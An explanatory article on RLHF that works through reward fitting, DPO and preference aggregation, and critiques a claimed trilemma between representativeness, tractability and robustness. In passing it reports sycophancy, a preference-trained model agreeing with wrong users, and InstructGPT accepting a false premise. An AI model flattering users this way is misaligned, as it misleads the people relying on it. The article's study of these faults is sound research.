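# Representativeness, tractability and robustness in RLHF: can a preference-trained model have all three?

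## How RLHF turns people's comparisons into a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is useful because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good one. The results therefore depend heavily on who makes the comparisons and how well their judgements apply beyond the cases they saw. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values, be tractable to train and remain robust to attack and changed conditions. Each of these goals affects a different part of the training process.

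### From comparisons to a reward

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition February 2026), the untuned Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to reproduce good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in detail for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts.

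Next, the tuned model produces several answers to one prompt, and an annotator (a person whose choices become training data) ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time to speed up the work, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually a copy of the tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for each answer.

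Getting from verdicts to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which, on a different scale, also underlies chess ratings:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one with a reward higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the probabilities. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and developers choose one by convention.

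Fitting then means choosing the rewards that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. In practice the developers minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower. The formula doesn't take into account who made the choice, and everyone's comparisons are combined to learn a single set of rewards.

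### From a reward to a policy

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the annotators. The model in training, now called the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, generates answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. The developers do not maximise the reward alone, though. They maximise

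average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, which is normally the model from the fine-tuning stage. The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

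This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. When β is small, modest differences in reward become large differences in probability.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can minimise the comparison loss directly on the policy's probabilities, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, however, so any effect that assumption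 has on disagreement remains.

### A population that disagrees

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the model's users fall into two groups that value the answers differently.

| Answer | Value to the 60% group | Value to the 40% group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | −0.27 |

The developers draw annotators at random from this population and ask about each pair equally often. Each annotator always picks the answer they value more. The larger group ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A. So A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each in 60% of that pair's comparisons.

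The last column follows from these three percentages. Put B's reward at 0. Swapping A with C and wins with losses leaves the data unchanged, so if A's reward is *a*, C's must be −*a*. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, or 1.2 together, which gives

1 / (1 + e^(−a)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)) = 1.2

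Trying *a* = 0.27 gives 0.567 + 0.632 = 1.199, which is close enough.

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 2 and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. In the data, A beats C 60% of the time. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise, predicting 57% for A over B, 63% for A over C and 57% for B over C.

More importantly, the labels record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. A member of the larger group prefers A to B by 0.2 and a member of the smaller group prefers B to A by 0.7, but each choice counts once. The labels also don't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's choices. If everyone had shared the ranking A, B, C but carelessly picked the wrong answer 40% of the time, the developers would have fitted the same three numbers.

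*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, describes preference training as an implicit voting rule, most notably the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. On this population, A earns 1.2 points per voter, B 1.0 and C 0.8. These win totals also determine the Bradley-Terry fit, so the two methods must rank the answers in the same order.

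β determines how strongly the policy follows the result. Suppose the reference model gives each answer with a probability of one third. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A about 43% of the time, B about a third and C about a quarter. With β = 0.1, it gives A 93% of the time, B 6% and C less than 1%, so a 60–40 split of opinion produces a policy that almost always gives A.

### Where the three goals enter

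Representativeness, meaning how well the trained policy reflects the values of a whole population, depends first on whose preferences are collected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI saved money by having most comparisons labelled only once, which makes it hard to find the prompts on which people differ. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average annotator may be the wrong target for text that mostly affects a minority.

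OpenAI checked whether the reward model had overfitted to the annotators it was trained on. The model predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that it mattered little which 40 people OpenAI hired from its screened pool. Because both groups came from the same screened team, the result has little bearing on people outside that pool.

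Robustness concerns how a model behaves after training, when prompts, people or labels differ from the ones the developers had. InstructGPT handled some changes well and others badly. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could write a story in French and answer questions about code. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few questions with false premises. And when a user explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than that of GPT-3, the model it started from. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without specifying the change, since a guarantee against corrupted labels, for instance, is different from a guarantee against unfamiliar prompts.

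Tractability concerns how many labels and how much computation training needs. The original recipe needed little of either. Ouyang and colleagues report that fine-tuning their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second) and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But that recipe consulted 40 people, and the claim by Sahoo and colleagues depends on how much more labelling and computation developers need as they ask for more representativeness and robustness.

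Computer scientists usually call a procedure tractable if the resources it needs grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sahoo and colleagues likewise count a procedure as tractable if the number of labels it needs is polynomial in the problem's dimension and the precision demanded, and the computation is polynomial in the number of labels and the dimension. They contrast this with exponential growth, where the problem's size appears in the exponent.

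For a problem of size 60, suppose one method needs 60², or 3,600, steps and another needs 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second finishes the first in under four millionths of a second and the second in more than 36 years. Increasing the size to 61 adds 121 steps to the first method and doubles the time the second one takes.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is only a rough guide to what is practical. The function n¹⁰ is polynomial, but at n = 60 it is about half of 2⁶⁰, which is far too large to be practical. Exponential growth can be harmless when the exponent is small, since 2¹⁰ is only 1,024. A proof that a method needs exponential resources is therefore worrying only to the extent that the quantity in the exponent is large in practice.

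### What human comparisons still do

Developers have added to the InstructGPT recipe since 2022, and Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. For mathematics and programming, much of the reinforcement learning uses automatic checks of whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, rather than human preferences. For other tasks, a second language model often compares the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles, a model picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and its choice becomes the training label. Rubrics extend this idea by giving each prompt a checklist, which a judge model marks. OpenAI publishes a description of how it intends its models to behave, called the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer directly to its safety policies.

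Price explains much of the shift to AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the book, he says AI feedback has since become the default. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. If that is right, the savings help with tractability much more than with representativeness, because collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias.

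People still take part in the process. Some of the studies Lambert reviews get the best results by sending the difficult comparisons to humans and the rest to a model, and he reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is one well-informed author's reading of an industry that discloses little. In the web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert acknowledges that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

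## The three-way trade-off as stated, and what the argument establishes

Sahoo and colleagues call their claim the Alignment Trilemma. In the abstract, they say they prove that a system that is both representative and robust at global scale needs computation that grows exponentially. The claim depends heavily on how they define the goals, because their definitions are much easier to satisfy than their argument assumes.

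### The definitions and the bound

Suppose each person could rate a trained policy on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal). In simplified notation, the policy has to meet three conditions:

- Representativeness: | estimated average rating − true average rating across the population | ≤ ε
- Tractability: number of labels ≤ poly(d, 1/ε), and computation ≤ poly(number of labels, d)
- Robustness: average shortfall in quality across perturbations ≤ δ

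Here ε and δ are small tolerances, d is the dimension of the problem, and poly(…) is some polynomial in the quantities in brackets. A perturbation is a change that the policy may encounter in use, whether an attacker causes it or conditions drift. The shortfall is the amount by which quality drops below the required level, or zero if it doesn't.

The claimed lower bound is that representativeness and robustness together cost at least on the order of

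κ × 2^(d_context) / (ε² × n × δ)

operations, where d_context is the number of dimensions that describe the context in which the policy answers. If a context consists of yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is a medical one, ten features give 1,024 possible contexts and every further feature doubles the number. Sahoo and colleagues state the result for ε ≤ 0.01 and δ ≤ 0.001.

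They also estimate that a joint guarantee would take between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵¹ operations. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the factor 1/(ε²δ) is 10⁷. If κ and n cancelled out, the low estimate would correspond to a d_context of about 30 and the high one to about 146, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the exponent, d_context.

The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, in 2022, took about 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly 500,000 times the low estimate. On the same assumptions, that much computation would be enough for a d_context of about 49. The comparison is less favourable if each "operation" in the bound is larger than a single multiplication, such as a run of the whole model.

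### Keep two, lose one

Three informal arguments support the claim, and each starts from a pair of goals that a developer insists on keeping.

The lower bound covers the case where a developer wants both representativeness and robustness. The developer then has to consult people widely and protect the policy in every context. The number of contexts grows exponentially, so the developer gives up tractability.

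A developer who wants a model to be both robust and tractable to train can represent only a narrow set of values. Sahoo and colleagues think the industry makes roughly this trade-off today. In their account, developers keep training tractable, achieve partial robustness and collect 10³ to 10⁴ samples from similar annotators, while true global representation would take 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples.

A developer who wants representativeness on a manageable budget uses that budget to collect preferences from many people. This leaves most contexts unexamined, so the policy is open to attack.

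All of this plausibly describes how limited resources run out. An impossibility proof would also have to rule out methods that need fewer resources, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer the trilemma as a single explanation for several known faults of RLHF, including preference collapse, in which a policy almost stops giving the answers that a minority prefers. But preference collapse does not require exponential complexity. The earlier example with two groups and three answers produced it in a calculation that fits on a page, and more resources would not have prevented it.

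Another is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users who are wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, cites a more direct explanation from Shapira and Benade. In their account, preference training can push a model towards or away from agreement, depending on the bias in the comparison data.

### What kind of result it is

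A NeurIPS 2025 workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models accepted the work as a position paper, which argues for a point of view. The preprint record from the end of November 2025 lists one version, and there seems to be no published reply. Sahoo and colleagues state the bound informally and include no proof in the paper. However, they answered "yes" to the question on the conference's standard checklist about whether each theoretical result comes with its full assumptions and a complete, correct proof.

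The paper's limitations section is more cautious than its abstract. It describes the complexity arguments as "sketches" and warns that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. It also acknowledges that the paper sets no thresholds for when a system is representative, tractable or robust enough in practice. The paper has no empirical evidence of where current systems stand, yet elsewhere it estimates that they operate with about 1,000 samples and an ε of about 0.3, and concludes that developers have a lot of room to improve before they reach any theoretical limit.

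Their recommendations mostly concern which goal to relax, and by how much. They want algorithms that approximate representative training more efficiently, perhaps building on MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group. They also suggest questioning users more closely where they disagree, sampling each part of the population separately, and modelling group and individual preferences in separate layers. Developers, they say, should disclose the estimated ε for each demographic group, the certified δ against specified attackers, and how they divided their budget.

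Sahoo and colleagues worry that developers will use intractability as an excuse for biased systems, and that high costs will concentrate development in a few rich organisations. Most of their recommendations make sense whether or not the bound holds. But requiring an ε for each demographic group is stricter than their own definition, which uses only one average for the whole population.

### An accurate average is cheap

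The following tests of the definitions are new analysis and do not come from a published critique. They start with the number of people a developer must consult.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average rating from m randomly drawn people misses the population's true average by ε or more. For ratings between 0 and 1,

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2mε²)

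To get the error below 0.01 with a failure probability of at most 0.001, a developer needs

m = ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) = 7.601 / 0.0002 ≈ 38,000

So about 38,000 people are enough, whether the population is one large city or the whole world, because the formula doesn't depend on population size. Opinion polls likewise don't need a larger sample for a large country than for a small one.

This figure is for a single fixed policy, whereas training searches among many. Extending the guarantee to K candidate policies means replacing the 2 inside the logarithm with 2K. Even 2¹⁰⁰ candidates would require only about 385,000 people. Having each person rate every candidate would be infeasible in practice, but the calculation shows that the number of people is not the source of the exponential complexity. Drawing a truly random sample of humanity would also be very hard, but that is a logistical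 problem, not one of complexity.

By the same formula, a thousand randomly drawn people would give an error of about 0.06, which casts doubt on the idea that today's systems are unrepresentative because they use only 1,000 or so samples. An error of 0.3 corresponds to about 42 people, which happens to be close to the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Those contractors supplied many thousands of comparisons, but extra labels from the same person add little information about anyone else. Because the contractors were not a random sample, the formula gives no guarantee about their average.

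More importantly, a policy can satisfy this definition and still serve many users badly. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives answer A has an average rating of 0.6, because 60% of users rate A at 1 and the other 40% rate it at 0. A developer who estimates that average at exactly 0.6 has achieved perfect representativeness (ε = 0), even though always giving answer B would have produced an average of 0.76.

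A stricter definition could justify a sample in the tens of millions. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average for each of 200 groups to within 0.01, with a 0.001 chance that any of the estimates misses. That takes about 64,500 people per group, or 13 million in total. The total grows only slightly faster than the number of groups, so it remains polynomial.

### A bland reply can pass

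Consider a policy that ignores the prompt and always apologises that it cannot help. Suppose that everybody rates this reply at 0.3.

The developer can estimate the average rating of a policy that always gives the same reply with ratings from 38,000 people, or far fewer if they all agree. Computing the reply takes almost no work. An attacker gains nothing by rewording a request, because the reply doesn't depend on the prompt. If the required quality is 0.3 or lower, the shortfall is zero and the policy meets all three conditions, which is enough to refute a claim that no system can.

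Nobody wants this policy, and the right repair is to require higher quality. The difficulty of the problem then depends on the threshold, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't specified what is sufficient. At a threshold of 0.3 the problem is trivial, and it may get hard as the threshold rises. If the threshold is high enough, no policy may meet it, because two groups want incompatible answers to the same question. Unlimited computing power wouldn't change that, so it would be a limit on representation rather than tractability.

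### The average perturbation and the worst one

Robustness in the definition is an average over perturbations. The argument for exponential cost, however, concerns protection against the worst one.

The two require vastly different amounts of computation. To check that a policy fails on no more than 0.1% of perturbations, a developer can test it on about 6,900 chosen at random. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in that many tests would be at most about 1 in 1,000. The number of tests needed does not depend on d_context. Finding a policy that passes may take more work than testing one, but nothing in the definition makes the search exponential.

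Now suppose there are 50 yes-or-no features, which give about 10¹⁵ contexts, and the policy fails in exactly one of them. It will almost certainly pass the random test, but an attacker who knows the bad context can exploit it every time. A developer who has no clue where to look can rule out such a failure only by examining every context.

Average-case robustness is a reasonable measure when ordinary use drifts in a known way, and worst-case robustness is more appropriate when attackers choose the prompts. But a lower bound for worst-case robustness does not apply to a system that only has to do well on average.

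### What the symbols leave open

The bound also contains a factor, κ, that Sahoo and colleagues never define, so readers can't tell how it affects the exponential growth. A fixed positive κ would make little difference, but one that halved with each added dimension would cancel the growth.

In the trade-off as stated, δ stands for two different things, and the meaning of dividing by δ depends on which one applies. If δ is the failure rate a system is allowed in use, a smaller δ is a stricter demand, so it makes sense that meeting it takes more resources. If δ is the chance that a statistical estimate is wrong, the resources needed normally grow with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 in the Hoeffding calculation raises the number of people from about 15,000 to 38,000, whereas dividing by δ would multiply the resources needed by 100.

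The formula also has n in the denominator, so the required computation falls as n grows. If n is the number of people, a large population would take less computation to serve than a small one, which is the opposite of the paper's thesis. Dividing by eight billion people, or about 2³³, would reduce 2^(d_context) to about 2^(d_context − 33). If n is the number of labels, the formula is easier to defend, since extra data can sometimes save computation and no polynomial number of labels would cancel the exponential. Without a proof, we can't tell which reading the bound supports.

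### Other claims called trilemmas

Several other papers describe a trilemma in RLHF or alignment. Their trilemmas involve different goals, and none of the papers contains the missing proof, so they are not independent support for this one.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, describe a conflict between diversity of tasks (rather than of people), cheap labelling and performance that carries over to many situations. Their model assumes an idealised human whose behaviour matches "collective human preferences", and they explicitly leave open how to determine those preferences. They blame the conflict on reward models that generalise poorly from limited data, and propose a new way of structuring preference data to reduce it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained policy converges to the idealised human's behaviour as the dataset grows without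 limit. Their trilemma therefore results from a shortage of data, and it can ease as methods improve.

Raheja and Pochhi (2025), in *The Alignment Trilemma*, divide misalignment into three parts: direct alignment, preserving a model's capabilities, and what they call meta-alignment. They argue that optimising these against one another can cause cycles of drift as people and AI systems adapt to each other. Their framework has no equivalent to the difficulty of representing a large population.

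The version with the most mathematics is by Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*. It holds that no method based on feedback can guarantee arbitrarily strong optimisation, perfect capture of human values and reliable generalisation under distribution shift, all at once. The argument centres on the gap between the reward a policy earns and its true value to people:

average gap ≥ c₁βε − c₂σ/√m − c₃ × shift

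In this formula, β is the optimisation pressure (the inverse of the KL weight used earlier), ε is the systematic error in the reward, σ is the noise in the labels, m is the amount of feedback, and the c's are positive constants. The idea behind the first term is sound. As pressure increases, the policy moves towards high-scoring answers, and if the reward model tends to overrate those answers, the gap widens.

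The inequality doesn't establish the trilemma, though. It subtracts the term for distribution shift, so a larger shift lowers the guaranteed gap, and the bound cannot show that shift widens the gap. Gaikwad also concludes that the gap grows without limit as pressure increases, but in the more rigorous version later in the paper, the reward and the true value both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. That version applies only up to a certain pressure, and it assumes that the reward model's errors rise with its scores.

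Gaikwad calls the trilemma a theorem in the body of the paper but writes in the abstract that the contribution is "not a definitive impossibility theorem". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a later survey of language model theory, presents it as a mathematical proof of impossibility. In another later survey, Ulurmak and Kurban adopt a similar set of three goals but call it an engineering checklist, and add that a method can improve on all three in a particular setting. Their reading is better, given the problems with the inequality.

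### The claim that can be defended

The argument does support a narrower claim, that when the problem has no structure to exploit, serving every group well under the worst change an attacker could choose requires exponential resources.

A counting argument is enough to show this. Suppose there are G groups and 2^d contexts, and a developer can find out whether a group would accept the policy's answer in a context only by checking that combination. Any unchecked combination could be a failure, so a guarantee takes G × 2^d checks. With 200 groups, that is about 210 million checks when d = 20 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ when d = 40.

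The conflict depends little on representativeness. With a single group, the developer still needs 2^d checks, so worst-case robustness and tractability already conflict for one person whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Going from one group to 200 increases the number of checks by less than adding eight yes-or-no features would. In a true trilemma, giving up any one goal would make the other two compatible, but giving up representativeness doesn't do that here. Representativeness would matter more if every combination of personal traits counted as a group, since 30 yes-or-no traits define about a billion groups. Even then, the number of groups with anyone in them could not exceed the number of people.

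Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* considers a set of agents, including humans, who must approximately agree on a number of objectives. It proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power lets them avoid substantial communication overhead. This lends weight to the general worry about diverse populations, but the theorem doesn't address training a policy to withstand attacks, so it can't replace the proof that Sahoo and colleagues left out.

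The condition about structure is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that a policy's quality is the sum of contributions from 50 yes-or-no features. There are still about 10¹⁵ contexts, but finding the worst takes only 50 steps, because we can choose the worse value of each feature separately. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but he makes a similar concession about proofs that checking the properties of neural networks is computationally hard. He notes that these are worst-case results, which don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

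Language models exploit some structure. InstructGPT could not have written its French story if training in one context had no effect on its behaviour in others, though its answer about eating socks shows that this kind of generalisation sometimes fails.

The repaired claim therefore applies to real systems only to the extent that these premises hold:

1. Representation means an acceptable result for every group, and a good average is not enough.
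2. The required quality is too high for a bland reply to meet, yet low enough that some policy could satisfy every group.
3. The policy must withstand the worst change in its ambiguity set (the set of possible shifts or corruptions against which a robust method must guard), and that set grows exponentially with the number of features.
4. Evidence about one group or context reveals little about the others, so a developer can't generalise from a modest number of checks.
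5. The exponent is large in practice.
6. A single policy has to serve everyone, with no adjustment for the person who is using it.

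## What it means to represent people who disagree

Under the repaired version of the trilemma, a population is represented only if every group gets an acceptable answer. Researchers also use "represented" in several other senses, which lead to different answers when people disagree.

### Eight targets for one population

The earlier three-answer example illustrates the differences. In it, 60% of users value answer A at 1.0, B at 0.8 and C at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0, B at 0.7 and C at 1.0.

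| Notion | What the developer aims for | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | The highest average value across people | B (0.76, against 0.60 for A and 0.40 for C) |
| Majority choice | An answer that beats every rival in a two-way vote | A (60% against B and 60% against C) |
| Borda count | The most two-way wins in total | A (1.2 points per voter, against 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C) |
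| Max-min | The best result for the worst-off group | B (0.7, against 0 for A and for C) |
| Proportional influence | Power over the outcome in proportion to a group's size | A on 60% of such prompts and C on 40%, unless the groups agree on B |
| Distributional pluralism | Answers in the same proportions as people's own choices | A 60% of the time, C 40% |
| Overton pluralism | Coverage of the range of views people hold | One reply that covers A and C, and probably B |
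| Steerable pluralism | Faithfulness to a perspective that someone specifies | A or C, depending on the perspective |

Majority choice and the Borda count select A because they don't account for how much people care, while mean value and max-min do and select B. If the policy can randomise, max-min does slightly better by giving B ten times out of eleven and C once, for an expected value of about 0.73 to each group.

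The three kinds of pluralism come from a classification by Sorensen and colleagues. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton model covers the positions people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility argues coherently from that priority. A distributional model, asked many times, gives each position in proportion to how many people hold it, perhaps 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

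Matching the spread of opinion can leave everyone worse off, even though it sounds fair. In the example, giving A 60% of the time and C 40% is worth 0.6 on average to the larger group and 0.4 to the smaller one. Always giving B is worth 0.8 to the larger group and 0.7 to the smaller. Distributional pluralism is much better suited to a model that simulates a survey than to one that gives advice. Proportional influence is more flexible, because two groups with 60% and 40% of the power could agree to trade their shares for B.

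A model can also match the overall spread of opinion while getting every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50%. Anyone claiming that a model is representative therefore has to specify whose opinions it should match, as well as which notion of representativeness they mean.

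The notions also need different information. Mean value and max-min require values that can be compared between people, while majority choice and the Borda count need only rankings. Ordinary RLHF collects pairwise choices, which provide enough information for majority choice and the Borda count but often not for mean value and max-min.

### Pooled training counts wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

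This follows because the best fit matches predicted wins to observed wins. An answer with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins in total.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging across people. An answer that someone desperately needs and one they mildly prefer both end up near the top of that person's scale.

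Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that seeing this information lowers utility by 0.05 for 80% of students and raises it by 0.9 for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.14, but four out of five comparisons favour the response without the information, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

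More comparisons can't fix this. Suppose the 40% group in the three-answer example valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.7. Their ranking would still be C, B, A, so every label would stay the same. But B's average value would fall to 0.52, and A, at 0.60, would become the best answer on average. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations using only the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic learning rule recovers the order of mean values for every population.

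Pooled training does better when each person's departures from the average value are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Under mild further conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by mean value. Disagreement caused by careless labelling might fit this pattern, but a minority's strong need for one particular answer doesn't.

Counting wins also makes the outcome depend on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, B′, that everybody ranks immediately below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.8 points. B now gets 0.4 against A, 0.6 against C and a full point against B′, for a total of 2.0. The Borda winner changes from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

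Annotators can exploit this. Suppose that in the original three-answer example, the smaller group falsely reports the ranking B, C, A. B then gets 1.4 points and A still has 1.2, so the group gets an answer worth 0.7 to it instead of one worth 0. The result is better on average in this case, but anyone with worse intentions could use the same tactic. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the incentive to misreport as a vulnerability of RLHF.

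They propose detecting such problems with a reward model that learns a spread of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. For one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labeling which was which. A low figure is a useful warning, but researchers can't tell from it alone whether the cause is a real difference in values or random error.

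### How a majority takes nearly everything

The Borda result concerns only the order of the rewards. How strongly the policy favours the winner depends on β and the starting model.

This is easiest to see with only two answers. If a share p of comparisons favours the first answer, the fitted difference in reward is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Putting that into the exact solution from earlier, with a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, yields

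odds of the first answer = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the split of opinion, so 60–40 stays 60–40. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds to the tenth power. A 51–49 split becomes 60–40, a 60–40 split becomes 98–2, and with a 70–30 split the policy gives the minority's answer about once in 5,000 responses.

In the three-answer population, where the fitted rewards are closer together, the policy with the same β gave A 93% of the time. That policy is worth 0.98 to the larger group and 0.05 to the smaller one, which is a clear case of preference collapse.

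A higher β preserves more variety by keeping the policy closer to the starting model, faults included. The starting model also has a large effect on the result. If it gives the majority's answer only 10% of the time, then with β = 0.1 and a 60–40 split, the policy gives that answer about 87% of the time instead of 98%. So the policy's proportions match the population's only by coincidence, for certain combinations of β and starting model.

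### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the score that a policy trained only for that group would get on the group's own reward, minus the score of the shared RLHF policy. Both scores include the KL penalty. Their bound is

gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

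Here η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. The remaining constants describe the reward model's features and the training objective. The bound is larger for small or unusual groups, which fits the examples above. The exact formula may be wrong, because the proof sketch squares a difference in rewards. Squaring explains the D², but it should also square ε and 1 − η.

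The word "impossibility" is also a little strong. The benchmark is a policy tailored to one group, and no shared policy can match that for two groups that want different things. Max-min makes the two groups' gaps from that benchmark more even but doesn't remove them. In the three-answer example, it picks B, which leaves gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 if we ignore the KL penalty, while A leaves gaps of 0 and 1.

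The proposed method has two stages. In the first, the developers choose a number of groups and start with a reward model for each. They assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refit each model to its annotators' choices, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of who made each comparison, which ordinary pooled training discards.

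At each step of training the policy, they next find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

To identify the worst-off group, max-min needs a convention for comparing satisfaction between groups, which can't be derived from pairwise choices. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest score.

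Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. In the artificial preference data, a group that wanted positive sentiment had 80% of the weight and a group that wanted brevity had 20%. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences were compatible.

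The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table shows the results for one pair of simulated groups. Accuracy is how often the single reward model correctly predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original.

| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
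|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 mix | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 mix | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
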